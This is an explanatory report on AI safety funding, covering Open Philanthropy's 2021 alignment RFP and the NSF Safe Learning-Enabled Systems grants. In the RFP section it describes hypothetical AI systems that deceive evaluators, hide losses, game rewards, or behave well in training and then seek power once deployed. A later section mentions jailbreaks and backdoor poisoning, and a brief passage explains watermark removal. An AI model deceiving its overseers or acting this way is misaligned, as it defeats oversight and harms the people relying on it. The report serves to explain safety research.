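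Unlike the other direct grants, David Krueger's was general. In April 2021, Open Philanthropy gave the University of Cambridge $250,000 over four years for what it called his "machine learning research". The grant was smaller per year than any other professor's here, but he could spend it on whatever he thought most useful. Open Philanthropy says it later gave Usman Anwar, one of the fellows it shared with the Future of Life Institute, £5,000 for research with Krueger. Both grants fit Dewey's plan to bring interested students and professors together.

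### The open call of 2021

Karnofsky and Berger hoped that inviting funding requests openly would turn up strong opportunities that Open Philanthropy's staff would otherwise have missed. The call for alignment projects was one attempt at this, and staff were unsure whether they would repeat it. Open Philanthropy posted an incomplete draft on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, and described the call as "an experiment for us". It asked for comments on the text but said it was unlikely to add or remove research directions.

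The subject was deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses large neural networks. One reader of the draft asked whether a later call would cover other kinds of AI. Open Philanthropy replied that it would happily fund projects that applied to both deep learning and other kinds, but would judge them by how well they dealt with the problems of deep learning. In hindsight, the focus on deep learning was a good choice, since the most capable systems of the following years were all large neural networks.

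The maximum grant rose from $750,000 to $1 million between the draft and final versions of the request for proposals, and the page limit for project descriptions fell from ten to five. Asya Bergal, who ran the request with Beckstead, published the final version on 28 October 2021 (abergal, 2021, *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP*). The deadline moved from 1 December to 10 January 2022, and then to 17 January.

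### Four ways training could go wrong

Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* begins with the views of Beckstead and Bergal, who warned that their colleagues might not share them. They thought it plausible that later this century AI would do the vast majority of productive work more cheaply than people. They feared that systems more capable than humans would acquire undesirable objectives, seek power and leave people with little or no influence over the future. Even developers who saw the danger might deploy such systems for economic or military reasons if safer ones took longer or cost more to build.

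The call focused on one approach to preventing this, in which human evaluators score a system's behaviour throughout training and the system learns to do what scores well. Beckstead and Bergal described four ways the approach could fail. A company might, for example, use it to train an AI system to manage its money, with accountants as the evaluators.

**Inadequate human feedback.** The system proposes contracts too complicated for the accountants to follow in the time they have. The contracts amount to theft but look profitable, so the accountants score them highly and the system learns to write more of them. This can happen without the system intending to deceive them.

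**Deceiving human evaluators.** The system has acquired an undesirable objective and understands the accountants and how they check its work. It deliberately hides losses where they won't look. Hiring more accountants may not solve this, because the system can adapt to them.

In **competent misgeneralization**, the accountants score everything correctly and the system behaves well throughout training. But it has learned to increase the balance shown on one screen, which in training always matched the company's real wealth. When the company expands into a country with different accounting rules, the balance no longer matches that wealth, and the system skilfully increases the balance while the company loses money.

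In deceptive misgeneralization, the system has an undesirable objective, recognises that it is in training, and behaves perfectly so that the company will deploy it. Once it controls real money, it pursues that objective.

The draft had instead listed two main failures, inadequate feedback and competent misgeneralization, with a deceptive version under each. This arrangement makes it easier to see what each remedy could achieve. Better feedback addresses the first pair, because the evaluators reward behaviour they would have punished if they had understood it. It does much less for the second pair, because evaluators are right to reward the behaviour they see in training. For deceptive misgeneralization, Beckstead and Bergal cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that observing an AI in a controlled environment can't establish that it is safe, because friendly and unfriendly systems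 would both have reason to behave well until someone let them out.

Of the four failures, competent misgeneralization is the closest to mainstream machine learning, which had long studied distribution shift. Researchers usually measure how much worse a model performs on new data, whereas a system with this failure performs as skilfully as before but pursues something its designers didn't want. The two deceptive failures assume a system that models its own training, which was speculative in 2021. Beckstead and Bergal also acknowledged that there might be good approaches to alignment that don't depend on human feedback, but the call was not about them.

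### Four research directions

The call invited proposals in four directions, each with its own longer description. Robustness was not one of them, but a professor who worked on adversarial examples could apply under the first direction if she connected her work to one of the failures above.

Steinhardt wrote the first direction, on measuring and forecasting risks, with input from Beth Barnes, an alignment researcher. It covered misgeneralization, abilities that appear unexpectedly as models grow, and reward hacking, in which a system scores well in a way its designers neither intended nor wanted. In one sample project, researchers would train models with two groups of human raters, one rushed and one careful, and test how often each model learned to produce bad answers that the rushed raters missed and the careful ones caught. They could repeat the experiment with larger models to estimate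 how much more careful people must be as models improve.

Steinhardt wanted reproducible measurements rather than thought experiments, theorems or single anecdotes. He was most interested in failures that would get worse as models became more capable, but larger models generally did better on existing robustness benchmarks. These benchmarks also mostly tested single classifications, whereas he thought the largest risks came from systems carrying out complex, coherent courses of action. He would also have welcomed a careful test for deception that found none.

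In *Measuring and forecasting risks from AI*, Steinhardt wrote that few people want to build harmful AI, but nobody knew how large the risks were or what form they would take. He cared about measuring the risks because he expected measurements to make it easier to raise money and effort to reduce them. He thought high-quality projects in the area could use $10 million or more.

Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy wrote the research direction *Techniques for enhancing human feedback*. It begins with the danger of training a powerful model to maximise something simple, such as quarterly profit. The easiest way for the model to do this might be to steal, or to manipulate whoever keeps the records. Human evaluators could penalise obvious theft, but they would miss theft they couldn't understand. If they penalised everything they couldn't understand, the model would be less useful, and competitors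 that trained on profit alone might win. Cotra therefore wanted techniques that let people give good feedback on work beyond their knowledge. This is the problem of scalable oversight, although she didn't use the term.

Cotra was especially interested in projects where non-experts evaluated work that requires expertise, such as legal advice, medical advice, programming or physics. Researchers might, for example, fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer medical questions and give lay raters various kinds of help in judging the answers. Doctors could then check which kind of help brought the lay ratings closest to their own. She also wanted to know how performance changed with the amount of human labour spent on feedback, since a technique that works only with unlimited labour would be too expensive for most developers.

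Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, wrote the third direction. Olah (2021) wanted researchers to "reverse engineer" trained networks into algorithms that people can understand, so that auditors could find safety problems nobody had anticipated. In one project, researchers might work out what a small group of artificial neurons computes together, then test their explanation by predicting what will happen when they change the neurons and checking the result. In another, they might study neurons that respond to several unrelated things, which make a network hard to understand one neuron at a time. Open Philanthropy particularly wanted methods that would work on larger models. It linked this direction to competent misgeneralization because a researcher who understands what a network has learned might notice that it has the wrong objective before it encounters a situation that reveals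 the problem.

*Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, a response from the time, takes seriously the doubt that anyone can do this for a network with billions of parameters, but supports the direction. It describes extremely detailed understanding of a tiny part of a network as the most exciting work, and leans slightly further that way than Olah did. It also expects that a model would find it hard to hide its reasoning from careful observers, and argues that even if a very advanced AI managed it, people would still have learned a great deal from studying less capable ones. This is a reasonable defence of the research, though it concedes that the method might fail on the systems that matter most.

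Owain Evans posted the fourth direction, on truthful and honest AI, with Bergal and Beckstead. The call defines a truthful system as one that avoids saying false things and an honest system as one that accurately reports what it believes. A system can meet either definition without meeting the other. For example, a model that repeats a popular myth it believes is honest but not truthful. A sample project would be a benchmark of questions that many people answer wrongly, to measure how often a model repeats the mistake. Measuring honesty is harder, because researchers first need a way to establish what a model believes.

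Open Philanthropy's justification for this direction was still incomplete when it asked for comments on the draft. It argued that making models truthful without reducing their performance could teach researchers how to prevent other failures, and left a note to "add other reasons why this is good". In the final version, it added that truthful or honest systems could report the consequences of their own actions, which would help people give better feedback. That is a sensible reason, but staff had apparently chosen the topic before they finished explaining how it would reduce the risk.

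### The terms

Academics, company employees and independent researchers could all apply for up to $1 million over at most two years. Open Philanthropy would consider a longer grant if outside rules required one. Each grant would pay for a single project and would not be renewable, though Open Philanthropy might invite a researcher who did outstanding work to apply for something larger. Two years is less than half of an American PhD, so a professor who took on a new student for the project would need other money to fund the rest of the student's degree. The three-year robustness grants were slightly better in this respect, and the five-year fellowships were much better.

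Applicants submitted a CV, a budget, an expected duration and a two-to-five-page project description. Staff planned to send applicants first-stage results by late February, follow up with questions or interviews, and decide by late March. Winners had to submit a three-page progress report every six months and a final report. This is more paperwork than a professor would expect with an unrestricted gift, but five pages is short for a proposal that could win $1 million.

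The draft application form limited university overhead to 10 per cent of direct costs. Under that limit, a $1 million grant leaves about $909,000 for research, compared with $667,000 at a 50 per cent rate. Open Philanthropy also encouraged applicants to request more computing power than academic grants usually cover. In the final call, it offered to pay for access to OpenAI's larger models, which OpenAI had recently started letting customers fine-tune. Without that access, university researchers would have had to use smaller public models such as GPT-2 and GPT-J-6B.

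### The question about impact

The project description had to explain which steps applicants would take and what people would learn if the project succeeded. It also had to explain how this result would help avoid the inadequate-feedback or misgeneralization failures, or otherwise make power-seeking AI less likely to take most or all influence from humanity. Open Philanthropy suggested spending most of the proposal on the first two points but said it would examine the third critically.

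This requirement was stricter than the fellowship's. But because of the word "or", an applicant could meet it by connecting her project to inadequate feedback, a practical problem for anyone who trains a language model on human ratings, without mentioning power-seeking AI. A professor who thought the takeover scenario far-fetched could therefore answer honestly and still meet the requirement. Open Philanthropy may have wanted this, because it was trying to attract people from outside its own circle.

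The question's effect on the choice of projects depends on how strictly staff judged the answers. Open Philanthropy published the winners' names and research directions, but not their proposals, project titles, or individual award amounts. We therefore can't tell from the list of recipients whether professors adapted their research to the call or mainly learned to describe existing research in its terms.

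### Who won

Open Philanthropy made the awards in April 2022. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*, updated in May 2025, lists 24 recipients.

| Direction | Number | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 6 | David Bau (Northeastern), Yonatan Belinkov (Technion), Eugene Belilovsky (Concordia), Ruth Fong (Princeton), Surya Ganguli (Stanford), Roger Grosse (Toronto) |
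| Measuring and forecasting risks | 2 | David McAllester (Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago), Michael Wellman (Michigan) |
| Enhancing human feedback | 7 | Yoav Artzi (Cornell), Samuel Bowman (New York University), Greg Durrett (Texas at Austin), Faramarz Fekri (Georgia Tech), Mohit Iyyer (Massachusetts Amherst), Daniel Kang (Illinois), Victor Veitch (Chicago) |
| Truthful and honest AI | 8 | David Blei (Columbia), Peter Clark (Allen Institute for AI), Dylan Hadfield-Menell (MIT), Tatsunori Hashimoto (Stanford), He He (New York University), Dan Klein (Berkeley), David Krueger (Cambridge), Colin Raffel (North Carolina) |
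| Other | 1 | Chelsea Finn (Stanford) |

Of the 24, only Clark was not at a university or similar teaching institution, and 20 worked in the United States. Earlier versions of the list differ. In 2022, Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* gave the total as $14,459,002. It also named 24 recipients, four of them without an institution: Monte MacDiarmid and Kevin Wang for interpretability, Gabriel Recchia for human feedback, and James Payor under a separate heading with Finn.

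By March 2024, the total had risen to $15,700,072. Open Philanthropy had removed those four names and added Ganguli, Kang and Krueger, bringing the list to 23. The May 2025 version added Belinkov and raised the total to $16,604,737. The latest list gives the impression that the call funded only researchers with institutions, although a sixth of the people on the first list had none. Open Philanthropy did not explain the changes. It may have made late awards or increased existing ones, and it may have removed the independent researchers to protect their privacy.

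All three versions introduce the names with "recipients include", so other people may also have received money, which makes any average uncertain. The latest total averages about $692,000 for each of the 24 people currently named, or about $593,000 if it still includes grants to the four independent researchers. Spread over two years, either amount is around three times what a typical robustness grant paid per year, and would cover several students and their computing.

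The open call spread the money among more universities than the fellowship had. Berkeley and Stanford, where most of the fellows were based, accounted for five of the twelve robustness grants but only four of the 24 names on the latest list. None of the twelve robustness researchers appears on that list. Karnofsky and Berger's hope of finding people whom networking had missed looks justified, though the funder already knew some of the winners. Krueger had received his direct grant a year earlier, and Kang had worked on the small robustness contract.

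More than half of the named recipients were funded for work on human feedback or truthful AI. Both directions suited researchers who already worked on language models, and Open Philanthropy's offer to pay for access to OpenAI's models made it easier for them to start. Only two named recipients were funded to measure risks. Even if both received the maximum grant, their total would be $2 million, a fifth of what Steinhardt thought the area could absorb. Perhaps few people applied, or the proposals did not meet his demanding criteria. Such work is also unusual in academic machine learning, where a method that improves performance is generally easier to publish than a careful measurement of how systems fail.

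Some recipients soon received more funding. Open Philanthropy followed Bau's award with $562,128 over two years for his research on interpreting large language models. In June 2022, two months after the awards, it also recommended $40,000 over three years for a project led by Bowman to develop a dataset and methods for alignment research on language models. The money went through the non-profit Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Language Model Alignment Research*.

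## How did the National Science Foundation program work, and what did it fund?

The National Science Foundation (NSF) chose the grant recipients for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems and regranted Open Philanthropy's $5 million to them. In the 2021 call, Open Philanthropy's own staff had chosen the winners. The NSF opened the program in February 2023 and made awards in two rounds. Most of the known projects concern robots, vehicles and other physical systems, and only a few concern the large language models behind chatbots.

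### The money and who controlled it

NSF planned to spend $10 million a year for two years, with proposal deadlines on 26 May 2023 and 16 January 2024. "Foundation" projects could receive up to $800,000 over at most three years, and "Synergy" projects could receive between $800,001 and $1.5 million over at most four. NSF expected to make up to five Foundation awards and four Synergy awards at each deadline, which would cost $10 million if every project received the maximum. The $20 million total probably includes Open Philanthropy's grant, in which case philanthropy paid a quarter of it and taxpayers paid the rest.

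These were total budgets, and NSF did not limit overhead, so universities could keep a larger share than under the draft terms of the 2021 call. But three or four years is long enough to support a student through most of a PhD.

The program was small by NSF's standards. The agency spent over $800 million on AI-related work in the 2023 financial year, according to GovCIO Media's *NSF Funded 500 New AI Programs in 2023 With More to Come*, so a $10 million round was little more than 1 per cent of that. But the program as a whole was large for academic AI safety, providing more than the $16.6 million from the 2021 call.

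NSF chose the grantees, while the philanthropies only observed. It barred the philanthropies' employees from taking part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators or by writing a letter of support. Grantees had to credit both philanthropies in their publications, and NSF shared the annual and final project reports with the philanthropies. Open Philanthropy could therefore see who had applied, what the reviewers thought and how the projects turned out, which would be useful to any funder looking for professors to support directly.

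The philanthropies had their best chance to shape the program before NSF issued its call. A person who announced the program online wrote that the negotiations had taken a year, and parts of the text resemble Open Philanthropy's earlier writing. NSF's examples of silent failures include a system "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is almost a definition of competent misgeneralization, one of the four failures in the 2021 call. NSF also said that safety might sometimes require reverse-engineering a model's internal logic, much as Olah had proposed. These similarities don't prove who wrote either passage, and neither would have seemed strange to an NSF reader who had never worried about AI takeover.

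Only universities and non-profit research organisations in the United States could apply. This ruled out companies, independent researchers and European groups like the one at Tübingen, whose robustness research Open Philanthropy had funded. Each investigator could join only one proposal per deadline and hold at most two awards.

### What a proposal had to contain

Applicants had 15 pages, three times the limit in the 2021 call. NSF returned proposals unread if they lacked any of four sections, called Components, Rationale, Safety Plan and Validation. Suppose a team wanted to study a delivery robot in a hospital:

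- Under Components, the team would describe the learned parts of the robot, such as a neural network that spots people in camera images, and explain why the robot needs them.
- The Rationale would say in plain language what "safe" means for the whole robot and why it matters. The team might promise that the robot will touch a person at most once in 10,000 trips.
- In the Safety Plan, it would list the conditions under which the promise holds, such as dry floors and working lights, and describe a partly or fully automated way to measure how safe the robot is.
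- Validation would explain how the team would test that method, for example in simulation and then on a small robot. A Synergy project had to include experiments on an actual learning-enabled system.

The promise had to be "end-to-end", covering the behaviour of the complete system. A robot whose camera network misses one person in 1,000 might still be safe if a separate sensor stops the wheels, while one with a more accurate network might be dangerous if its brakes respond too slowly. NSF would accept evidence from systematic tests in realistic but pessimistic conditions, and did not insist on a mathematical proof for every possible input, which it thought might be impossible.

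Michael Littman, the NSF division director responsible for AI, compared the aim to civil engineering, where people have learned from a long history of failed projects how to build without hurting anybody. He said the software field had not fully adopted this culture, and that a safety guarantee also had to hold while a system kept learning.

This format suited some fields better than others. Researchers in control theory, who design the rules machines use to steer themselves, could fill in the four sections almost from habit, because they routinely state their assumptions, define a set of safe states and try to show that the machine stays inside it. Although NSF allowed definitions based on experiment and explicitly included general-purpose models that other people later adapt to many uses, someone who studies chatbots would struggle to define a harmful answer as precisely.

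### What NSF refused to fund

NSF excluded research on learning-enabled systems that did not also focus on safety, including applications of existing machine-learning methods that ignored issues such as rare failures, uncertainty and changing conditions. It also excluded work on securing systems against adversaries and research that would increase safety "primarily as a downstream effect" of improving ordinary performance measures, such as accuracy on standard tasks.

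NSF gave no reason for the third exclusion, though it may have wanted to avoid overlap with its computer security programs. The exclusion is striking because Open Philanthropy had just spent more than $5 million on adversarial robustness. Researchers could still search for the worst case to test a system. A University of Virginia project, for example, generated "adversarial" traffic scenarios to test self-driving cars. But a proposal to stop vandals from fooling the same cars with altered road signs would have been out of scope.

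People disagreed online about the second exclusion. Some people concerned about AI risk worry that safety research can speed up dangerous AI by making systems more capable. The person who announced the call told them that NSF had ruled out research with large side effects of this kind. A reader replied that the exclusion was much narrower. The reader said it would rule out a project that made a system safer only by removing ordinary incompetence, but might still allow one that gave a model better awareness of its own situation, or one whose tools were more useful for building AI than for making it safe.

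NSF's test considered only how a project would improve safety, so it was not the rule against advancing capabilities that some people wanted. A team that proposed to raise a medical model's accuracy from 94 to 96 per cent, on the grounds that patients would suffer fewer errors, would fail the test. But a team that taught the model to recognise unfamiliar cases would pass, even if the main result was that a company could sell the model to more hospitals. The exclusion was still of some use because it blocked the easiest way of relabelling ordinary research as safety work.

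### The first round

NSF's announcement of the first awards listed 11 projects worth $10.9 million in total, an average of about $991,000 each. The table groups them by the kind of system or problem described in NSF's summaries. The largest group is broad because it combines physical systems with control and reinforcement learning, which overlap mostly in robotics.

| Group | Institutions | Subject |
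|---|---|---|
| Generative models | Harvard | Theoretical assurances and fail-safes for systems like ChatGPT |
| Generative models | UCLA, Illinois | Checking and enforcing safety constraints on models that generate sequences |
| Out-of-distribution detection | Wisconsin–Madison | Recognising data unlike the training data |
| Robotics, vehicles, power and control | Princeton | A supervisor that monitors robots and intervenes |
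| Robotics, vehicles, power and control | Virginia Tech, Berkeley | Power systems under rare or unexpected events |
| Robotics, vehicles, power and control | Michigan, Arizona State, Ohio State | Safety guarantees for reinforcement learning |
| Robotics, vehicles, power and control | Pennsylvania | Robots that learn from logical specifications |
| Robotics, vehicles, power and control | Illinois, South Carolina | Autonomous systems that adapt to unknown obstacles |
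| Robotics, vehicles, power and control | Pennsylvania, Berkeley | Linking a system's design to what it meets in use |
| Robotics, vehicles, power and control | Virginia | Stress tests for self-driving software |
| Robotics, vehicles, power and control | Nebraska–Lincoln, Augusta | Verifying the safety of autonomous systems |

Eight of the 11 projects are in the last group, two concern generative models, and one concerns out-of-distribution detection. One could reasonably put the Michigan project in its own group, because a better theory of reinforcement learning could also apply to language models. That would still leave seven projects about machines that move or supply power.

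None of NSF's 11 summaries mentions reverse-engineering a model or interpreting its internals, although the call had invited such work. Perhaps few people proposed it, since researchers who study the inside of language models had little reason to see their subject as "learning-enabled systems". Or reviewers may have doubted that it could support the precise guarantees NSF wanted. NSF keeps rejected proposals confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether either explanation is right.

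### A robot in the kitchen

The University of Pennsylvania project on logical specifications shows what a guarantee might look like in robotics. Rajeev Alur, Osbert Bastani, Dinesh Jayaraman and Eric Wong planned to train a robot to cook pasta and set a table, and to test it in a mock kitchen (Mallon, 2023, *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*).

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a robot that earns points for filling a pan quickly may learn to slosh boiling water over the stove. The Pennsylvania team planned to replace the points with a logical specification of what must happen, in which order, and what must never happen. Pictures of water boiling and of water spilling would show the robot what those terms in the specification meant, so that it could check whether either was happening.

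This creates a second problem, because the robot's vision can be wrong. The word "conformal" in the project's title refers to conformal prediction, a method that attaches a guarantee to uncertain predictions. Suppose the researchers have 99 labelled images that they did not use in training, and score how badly the model's output fits the correct label for each. To include the right label at least 90 per cent of the time, they use the 90th-smallest score as a cut-off. (With *n* images and an allowed error rate of *α*, the cut-off is the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.) For a new image, the model returns every label that scores no worse than the cut-off. If it returns both "spilling" and "not spilling", the robot should slow down or look again.

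The method works with any model, since a poor one just returns more labels. But it assumes that new images resemble the 99 old ones, which may not hold in a different kitchen. A guarantee for each step is also much weaker than one for the whole meal. If a recipe has 20 steps and the robot judges each one correctly 99 per cent of the time, with independent errors, it completes all 20 without a mistake only about 82 per cent of the time.

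The team therefore also planned to have the robot monitor its own work, and to create laboratory situations designed to expose its failures before it was used in homes. Jayaraman hoped that within ten years his mother could leave kitchen chores to a robot. By February 2025 he was presenting work on specification-guided safety for robots that learn from vision, and Bastani had a poster on using specifications and language models to design reliable rewards.

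Mallon describes another Pennsylvania project in a companion article. Because nobody can list every danger in advance, Nikolai Matni and George Pappas planned to address safety both before and after deployment. Before deployment, they would train a robot in many randomly varied environments, including the worst they could foresee. After deployment, the robot would try to detect situations outside its training, balance caution against the value of learning more, and send the new data back to the designers. They planned to test a four-legged robot in a search-and-rescue exercise. Matni pointed out that such a robot learns more about safety from one slip on a patch of oil than from hours of walking on flat ground.

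Matni later gave a talk entitled "Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Controlling an Unknown System". Domain randomization, which means training on varied versions of an environment, is the first half of the plan. Showing that it needs relatively little data would be useful for handling dangers the designers can foresee. The second half, which is harder, concerns dangers they can't foresee, and Matni accepted that he might lose a few robots in the process.

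The Nebraska–Augusta team stayed closer to traditional verification. According to Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*, the researchers planned a new formal language for statements about what a system does over time, such as "the car always keeps clear of the barrier and eventually reaches the exit". A computer could then give a yes-or-no answer on whether the system satisfies the statement, along with a numerical measure of safety. They planned to test the method on small self-driving cars. One of the researchers, Dung Hoang Tran, presented the language in 2025.

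### A watermark for generated text

The Harvard researchers proposed mathematically rigorous ways to keep generative AI from straying from its intended behaviour, in both the near and the long term. The best-documented outcome is a negative result, "The Impossibility of Strong Watermarking", which Hanlin Zhang presented at a meeting of the program's grantees in February 2025.

A watermark here is a hidden statistical pattern. For example, a company might make its chatbot slightly favour certain words. Readers wouldn't notice, but a detector could recognise the text as machine-written. A strong watermark would be one that nobody could remove without making the text noticeably worse.

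The argument against strong watermarks is that someone can remove one without knowing what it is. Suppose a student wants to hand in a generated essay. She changes a phrase at random, keeps the change if the essay is still as good, and repeats this many times. Eventually her essay is close to a random choice from all the essays of that quality. Most of those can't carry the watermark, or the detector would constantly flag essays that people wrote themselves, so the watermark disappears. The argument requires that she can judge quality and make changes that preserve it, and both become easier as AI improves.

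Watermarks are still useful, because most students won't bother to remove them, but a government can't rely on them against someone determined. A person who removes a watermark is an adversary, so the Harvard group's work came close to a subject that NSF had declared out of scope. A theory group can move into a new subject as its results suggest more easily than a team that has promised to build a robot.

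### The second round

NSF doesn't appear to have published a comparable list for 2024, but one can reconstruct much of it from university announcements, award records and the program of that grantees' meeting. The ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI* lists 21 short talks by funded investigators. Eleven talks match ten first-round projects, since Nebraska and Augusta each sent a speaker for the same project. Another, by Claire Tomlin of Berkeley, could belong to either round. The other nine probably come from the second round.

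| Lead researchers | Subject | Known amount |
|---|---|---|
| Han Zhao and Tong Zhang (Illinois) | False, inconsistent and harmful output from language models | $800,000 |
| Hanghang Tong and Jingrui He (Illinois) | Safe graph neural networks | $800,000 |
| Andreas Malikopoulos (Cornell) and Kyriakos Vamvoudakis (Georgia Tech) | Safe learning for control | $400,000 at Georgia Tech |
| Daniel Brown (Utah) | Learning goals from human feedback | $439,425 |
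| Momotaz Begum and Sajay Arthanat (New Hampshire) | Robots that help older people stay at home | $1,499,417 |
| Sandhya Saisubramanian (Oregon State) and others | Robots that follow human norms | Not known |
| Lars Lindemann (Southern California) | Groups of learning-enabled machines | Not known |
| Tianyi Zhang (Purdue) | Testing self-driving cars in near-collisions | Not known |
| Xueru Zhang (Ohio State) | Long-term safety of "human-AI ecosystems" | Not known |

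NSF had planned nine awards, so the list may be complete. But Princeton's first-round project is missing from the talks, and a second-round project could be missing too. The known amounts total about $3.9 million of the $10 million NSF had planned for the round.

Zhao and Zhang's grant is the clearest example of work on large language models. *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models* (Adams, 2024) reports that they wanted a model to respond sensibly to rare events and unfamiliar inputs, give logically consistent answers in similar contexts, and serve its user's objectives without false or misleading information. They called the third aim "alignment safety", a narrower use of "alignment" than Open Philanthropy's because it concerns what a model tells its user.

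Existing checks often depend on people to label a model's answers, which is slow, and the labels vary from person to person. Zhao and Zhang wanted measures that a computer could calculate from the output alone. They planned to use optimal transport, a branch of mathematics that measures the distance between two distributions as the least effort needed to reshape one into the other, as if they were heaps of earth. For example, a researcher could ask a model the same medical question in two wordings, collect many answers to each, and calculate the distance between the two sets. A large distance would show that the wording was affecting the answer.

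However, this measures consistency rather than truth, so a model that repeats the same myth in every wording would score well. The researchers also planned to compare answers with documents retrieved from the internet, which helps only when the documents are accurate. To reduce unsafe answers, they would further train models whose weights they could change and rely on repeated prompting for closed commercial models.

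The other Illinois project, on safe graph neural networks, was further from the concerns of people who fear AI takeover. A graph neural network learns from things and the links between them, such as bank accounts and payments. *NetSafe* (Tong and He, 2025), the project's slides for the grantees' meeting, defines safety as assured performance in the face of hazards, meaning outside disturbances and changes in the data. This is robustness under distribution shift applied to another kind of model. The grant was again the maximum for a Foundation project (Adams, 2024, *Illinois team receives NSF grant for safe graph neural networks*).

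The Cornell–Georgia Tech project is typical of the program's work on control. "Model-free" reinforcement learning learns by trial and error which actions work, while "model-based" learning first builds a model of how the world responds and uses it to plan. Vamvoudakis intended to combine them by using the learned model to predict how well a safe policy would behave, then adjusting the actions, according to Georgia Tech's *AE Professor's Research Aims to Improve Decision-Making in Artificial Intelligence*. He also wanted the learning to finish within a preset time, since a drone in a gust of wind could crash before a slower method found the safe action. Slides by Malikopoulos and Vamvoudakis (2025) describe plans to test the work in a scale-model city with robotic cars and in a virtual-reality driving simulator.

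The project's public summary, in CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, repeats a long sentence from NSF's call with one word changed. Applicants often and legitimately echo a funder's language, so a project summary is poor evidence of whether the money changed a researcher's direction. Vamvoudakis was an established specialist in control and reinforcement learning. Around the same time, he had $480,000 from the Army Research Office for work on autonomous systems that face attackers, a subject NSF's program excluded.

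Two projects explicitly used the language of alignment. Brown opened his slides for the 2025 meeting with the question of how to get AI systems to do what people actually want, which he labelled "The Alignment Problem". *High-Confidence Guarantees for Safe Reward and Policy Learning Under Uncertainty* (Brown, 2025) lists three aims: to calculate how badly a system might perform after learning its goals from human feedback, to develop short tests of whether a system's goals match a person's, and to train systems that behave acceptably while still unsure what the person wants.

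The third goal deals most directly with a fear behind the 2021 call. A household robot may be unsure whether its owner minds it moving her papers. If it maximises its best guess at her goals, it may tidy them away, whereas a robot that allows for several possible goals will leave them alone because a mistake could do real harm. Open Philanthropy could easily have funded this project. The NSF grant, which ran from 2024 according to Brown's CV, let him continue a line of work he had already begun, since he had published on checking a machine's values in 2021.

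The Oregon State project is about robots that break rules nobody thought to write down. *No Bad Surprises* (Saisubramanian, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that swerves dangerously to avoid traffic cones. Part of the team was expressing norms in deontic logic, the logic of what one must or may do, so that a robot would pursue its mission only in ways the norms allowed. Another part had developed MAPLE, a method that learns a person's preferences from their choices and their spoken or written explanations. It picks questions that are easy to answer and reduce its uncertainty about those preferences. In the team's tests, it needed fewer questions and estimated the preferences more accurately than the alternatives tested.

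The same team also built a navigation system that uses a camera and GPS to guide a robot through a city without a detailed map. The system learned from human preferences about where to go, and the team reported a two-kilometre autonomous run. The purpose was safer navigation, but being able to cross a city without a detailed map also makes a robot more capable. NSF's second exclusion allowed this sort of project, and most of the program's reviewers would have seen the extra capability as a benefit.

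The largest known award in the round went to a University of New Hampshire project on robots that would learn from human demonstrations how to help older people at home. The award was $1,499,417, which was $583 below the limit, according to the university's *Learning Safe Policy from Human Demonstrations to Support Robot-Assisted Aging-in-Place*. *A Neurosymbolic Approach for Safe Multi-Agent Systems* (Lindemann, 2025) lists several applications for Lindemann's project, including warehouses, wildfire prevention and earthquake recovery.

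### The grantees meet the language-model researchers

NSF required its grantees to meet every year. Alur hosted the February 2025 meeting at the University of Pennsylvania. According to *Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025), most of the program's investigators came from control theory, formal methods or cyber-physical systems (software that controls physical equipment), so the organisers invited specialists in machine-learning theory and language models from outside the program. This in effect corrected for the imbalance of fields that NSF's call had produced.

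One of the four working groups, led by Greg Durrett, discussed attacks and defences, which NSF had excluded. Open Philanthropy had funded Durrett through the 2021 call. The group covered jailbreaks, theft of private data from models, and poisoned training data that makes a system misbehave when it receives a secret signal. It thought poisoning deserved more attention in robots and in AI agents that use other software. The line NSF had drawn in 2023 between safety and security is hard to maintain for such systems, because an attack can make them unsafe, as when a delivery robot obeys a malicious sign.

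Alur and colleagues acknowledged limits in the program's favoured methods. Formal verification gives strong guarantees but works poorly on large systems, and many important properties have no mathematical definition. Statistical guarantees are more practical, but they can miss rare events and are brittle when conditions change. Strict bounds on the behaviour of language models are difficult to achieve. Participants also worried that designing for exaggerated worst cases could make a system less safe by making it too cautious, for example if a car braked for every shadow.

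They argued for public money on the grounds that safety is hard to sell, so companies give it lower priority. Coefficient Giving made a similar argument to other donors later that year. The research agenda that Alur and colleagues drew from the meeting included agents, uncertainty, interpretability and certification, but its representative problems did not include AI that deceives its overseers or seeks power.

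### After the program

NSF has since archived the program's page, and there is no sign of a third round. The agency had planned only two, so the lack of a third isn't evidence that it was disappointed. Zhao and Zhang had expected to ask NSF for further support when their grant ended, and will now have to seek it from other NSF programs. The existing grants continue. Arizona State University's *Safe Distributional-Reinforcement-Learning-Enabled Systems* is scheduled to end in September 2027, so it is too early to judge the program by its final results.

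The nearest successor is AI Forge, a program of university research on AI for national security. NSF announced it in June 2026 with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US armed forces. The two agencies developed it with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that works with AI companies on testing and standards. The program covers interpretability, control and adversarial robustness, the three subjects for which the White House's AI Action Plan had called for such a program.

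A subject that NSF had excluded in 2023 thus became a third of the new program, probably because the customer is the military, whose enemies will try to fool its systems. The part on control is meant to provide evidence that today's models stay within set limits, and to prepare for keeping "meaningful human control over future, more capable AI systems". An Open Philanthropy call could have used similar wording, but NSF and DARPA justify the work by national security, and their announcement names no philanthropic partner.

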